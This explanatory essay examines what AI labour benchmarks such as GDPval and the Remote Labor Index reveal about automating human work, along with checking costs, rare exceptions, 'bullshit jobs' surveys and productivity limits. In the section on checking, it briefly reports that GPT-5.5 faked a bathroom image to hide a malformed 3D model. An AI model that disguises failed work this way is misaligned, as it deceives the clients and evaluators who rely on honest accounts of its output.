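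The results varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 45 to 48 per cent on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations but only 14 per cent on plain text. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, and attractive layouts may also have influenced some judges.

Newer models are much better, but the most recent public ranking doesn't compare them with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models the same kind of task and rates them against each other. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with a rating of 1866, so it tends to beat other models, but the rating doesn't measure how often it would beat a professional.

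Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sets a harder test, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

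In October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 per cent, while the next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

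Better models don't account for all of this rise. By July, the organisers had raised the computing budget per project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had added a second AI agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. With only 240 projects, chance matters too. A 95 per cent confidence interval around Fable 5.2's score would run from about 35 to 48 per cent. But neither chance nor a larger budget seems likely to explain most of the increase from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent.

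The Center for AI Safety says the best score has been doubling every three months, and suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a forecast and that no percentage can exceed 100. Two more doublings would push the score above 100%, so its growth must slow soon. The past year's results don't show whether the last projects will be much harder than the first.

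### Why the two tests differ

When both tests were new, the best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the GDPval tasks, while the best system could complete only one freelance project in forty. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* points to the instructions as a reason for the gap. GDPval tasks come with detailed specifications, while freelance clients often leave a lot unsaid. The freelancer then has to work out what the client wants, and AI's earlier difficulties with long, loosely specified work suggest that this is a real obstacle.

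The type of work also matters, because a model can write an excellent report without being able to produce the video, sound or three-dimensional models that many freelance projects require, or to keep a project's files consistent with each other. Among the early failures on the Remote Labor Index, some of which fell into several categories, 45.6 per cent involved poor quality, 35.7 per cent incomplete work, and 14.8 per cent inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views.

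The two tests even put the models in opposite orders. Opus 5.5 is 36 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the GDPval ranking, so it should win about 55 per cent of their direct comparisons, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. On the freelance projects, Fable 5.2 succeeds almost twice as often. Results for a particular kind of work are therefore a better guide to whether AI can do it than an overall ranking, which can hide large differences.

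Neither test supports a simple link between how demanding a job is for people and how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

The results also don't show what share of human work AI could take over. The freelance test leaves out physical work, direct contact with clients, and projects that take a long time to evaluate. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that score better on such tests to be more useful. But they think the tasks in both tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

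Checking also takes time. Suppose a client gives Fable 5.2 projects that would each take a freelancer 11.5 hours, spends an hour checking each result, and pays a freelancer to redo the 58.7 per cent that fail. The average project still requires 1 + 0.587 × 11.5, or about 7.8 hours of human work. Checking therefore reduces the saving from 41 per cent of the hours to roughly a third.

Having AI do the checking would save that hour, but it has been unreliable. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of the work the judge passed was not good enough. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the three-dimensional model to see that it was malformed.

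### Rare exceptions

A job can be routine for most of the day and still depend on judgement. Suppose an insurance clerk handles 1,000 claims a month. Of these, 980 follow a standard procedure and take five minutes each, while 20 are unusual and take two hours each. The unusual claims are 2 per cent of the total but take a third of the clerk's time (40 of about 122 hours).

If AI handled the standard claims and always recognised the unusual ones, the clerk could deal with about three times as many claims. If the clerk had to spend a minute on every claim to find the unusual ones, the increase would be only about twofold. If nobody looked for them, AI would apply the standard procedure to all 1,000 claims and get some of the most important ones wrong. As with any weak step in a job, the damage would then depend on whether someone could notice and correct the mistakes.

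Counting hours also understates the value of judgement that is rarely needed. An airline pilot may spend an entire career on normal flights, and a diary study would record almost nothing but routine activity. Passengers still want someone in the cockpit who can land safely after both engines fail. Like insurance, the pilot's strongest abilities are valuable even when they aren't used.

Automating the routine part can weaken these abilities. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers tend to automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the hardest situations. The operator then gets less practice at ordinary work and may be less able to take over when something unusual happens. The insurance clerk may have learned to recognise a strange claim by handling thousands of normal ones.

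### Work that produces little

The anthropologist David Graeber popularised the claim that much modern work has no value. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he defined a bullshit job as one so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence. He relied partly on a 2015 poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. He added the useless parts of useful jobs and concluded that at least half of all work could disappear without making any real difference.

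Larger surveys suggest that far fewer people consider their own work useless. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used answers from about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) used a survey of working conditions in Europe, and *'Bullshit' After All?* (Walo, 2023) used a similar American survey of 1,811 workers.

| Survey | What workers said | Share (per cent) |
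|---|---|---|
| British poll, 2015 | My job makes no meaningful contribution to the world | 37 |
| Dur and van Lent, 47 countries | My job is not useful to society | 8 |
| Soffia and colleagues, European Union, 2015 | I rarely or never feel that I do useful work | 4.8 |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | I rarely or never feel that my work is useful and helps society | 19 |

The wording probably explains part of the difference, since a hairdresser may be sure her work is useful and still hesitate to say it contributes to "the world". In Dur and van Lent's data, another 17 per cent of workers neither agreed nor disagreed that their job was useful, which brings the total with doubts to about a quarter. Graeber also believed the problem was growing, but Dur and van Lent found no trend, and the European figure fell from 7.8 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2015.

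The surveys differ on who feels useless. Graeber expected office workers to feel this way, but not people such as refuse collectors, whose absence everyone would notice. Soffia and colleagues found that refuse collectors and cleaners were more likely than many office workers to doubt their usefulness. They think bad management is largely to blame, since people who get little respect at work, or no chance to use their own ideas, come to feel that the work is pointless. When Walo compared people with similar working conditions, workers in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless, which partly supports Graeber.

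People can misjudge whether their work is useful. Refuse collectors who feel unappreciated still do work that a city needs. Other people may be proud of work that achieves nothing, or that benefits their employer only at someone else's expense. If two soft drink companies advertise only to take customers from each other, both marketing departments may feel useful whenever they win some back, even though the companies together sell no more than before. A survey can't measure this kind of waste. A better test would be to stop some of the work for a while and see what anyone loses.

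A task's value to society doesn't determine how hard it is for AI. Advertising campaigns with no value to society might still require real talent, so their uselessness wouldn't make them easier for a machine to produce. Cleaning a hospital is valuable and doesn't require advanced mathematics, yet much of it is still hard for robots.

### What happens to output

Suppose that most work hours really are within AI's reach. If AI takes over a share a of the hours at no cost, and the remaining work takes as long as before, output per human hour can rise at most by a factor of

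1 / (1 − a)

If AI does 70 per cent of the hours, output can rise to at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, times its original level. At 90 per cent, the limit is ten times. The step from 70 to 90 per cent therefore triples the possible output, although it covers only 20 per cent of the hours. Output reaches the limit only if people spend all the time they save on the remaining work and there is demand for the extra output.

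This calculation assumes that the automated work was necessary. Imagine a consultant who spends 28 hours of a 40-hour week on internal reports that nobody reads, and the other 12 hours advising clients. If AI writes the reports and she goes home early, or if it writes ten times as many reports, her useful output doesn't rise. She could spend the free time on clients and help 3.3 times as many, but her employer could have achieved the same by cancelling the reports. So even if AI can do the work that fills a large share of people's hours, it may not add much to what they produce.

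Programming gives an early indication of what happens in practice. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads (summarised in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

In a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan divides most mental work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. He thinks each part takes up roughly a third of a software engineer's job. AI now does most of the coding, and he says the time saved now goes to the other two parts.

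The figures fit this division surprisingly well. If coding takes a share c of the total time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

For output to rise by 30 per cent, c has to be about 0.36, close to Narayanan's third. This could be a coincidence. The 180 per cent figure is the largest of the estimates, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean that programmers finish the same work faster, since AI may also lead them to write more code for each release.

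Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who interviewed Narayanan, asks whether the limit applies only to the present stage of the technology. Companies might design themselves around AI from the start and let AI agents choose problems and test the results. If AI did all the coding and half of the deciding and delivering, people would work a third of the original hours, and the limit would rise from 1.5 to 3 times the original output. It would rise less if people needed extra time to oversee the agents.

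Freelance work may also be changing as AI takes over some of its tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, and clients who order AI-related work may have more money to spend. But if people use the time AI saves them to take on bigger projects, the share of their work that needs strong abilities could grow even as AI does more of the total.

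The lack of an increase in downloads is harder to interpret. The additional software may be worth little, or it may be good but users haven't found it yet. Users also have limited time, so ten new calendar apps might mostly compete for the same people. An improved version of an existing program could save its users hours a week without attracting new ones, and download counts wouldn't measure that benefit.
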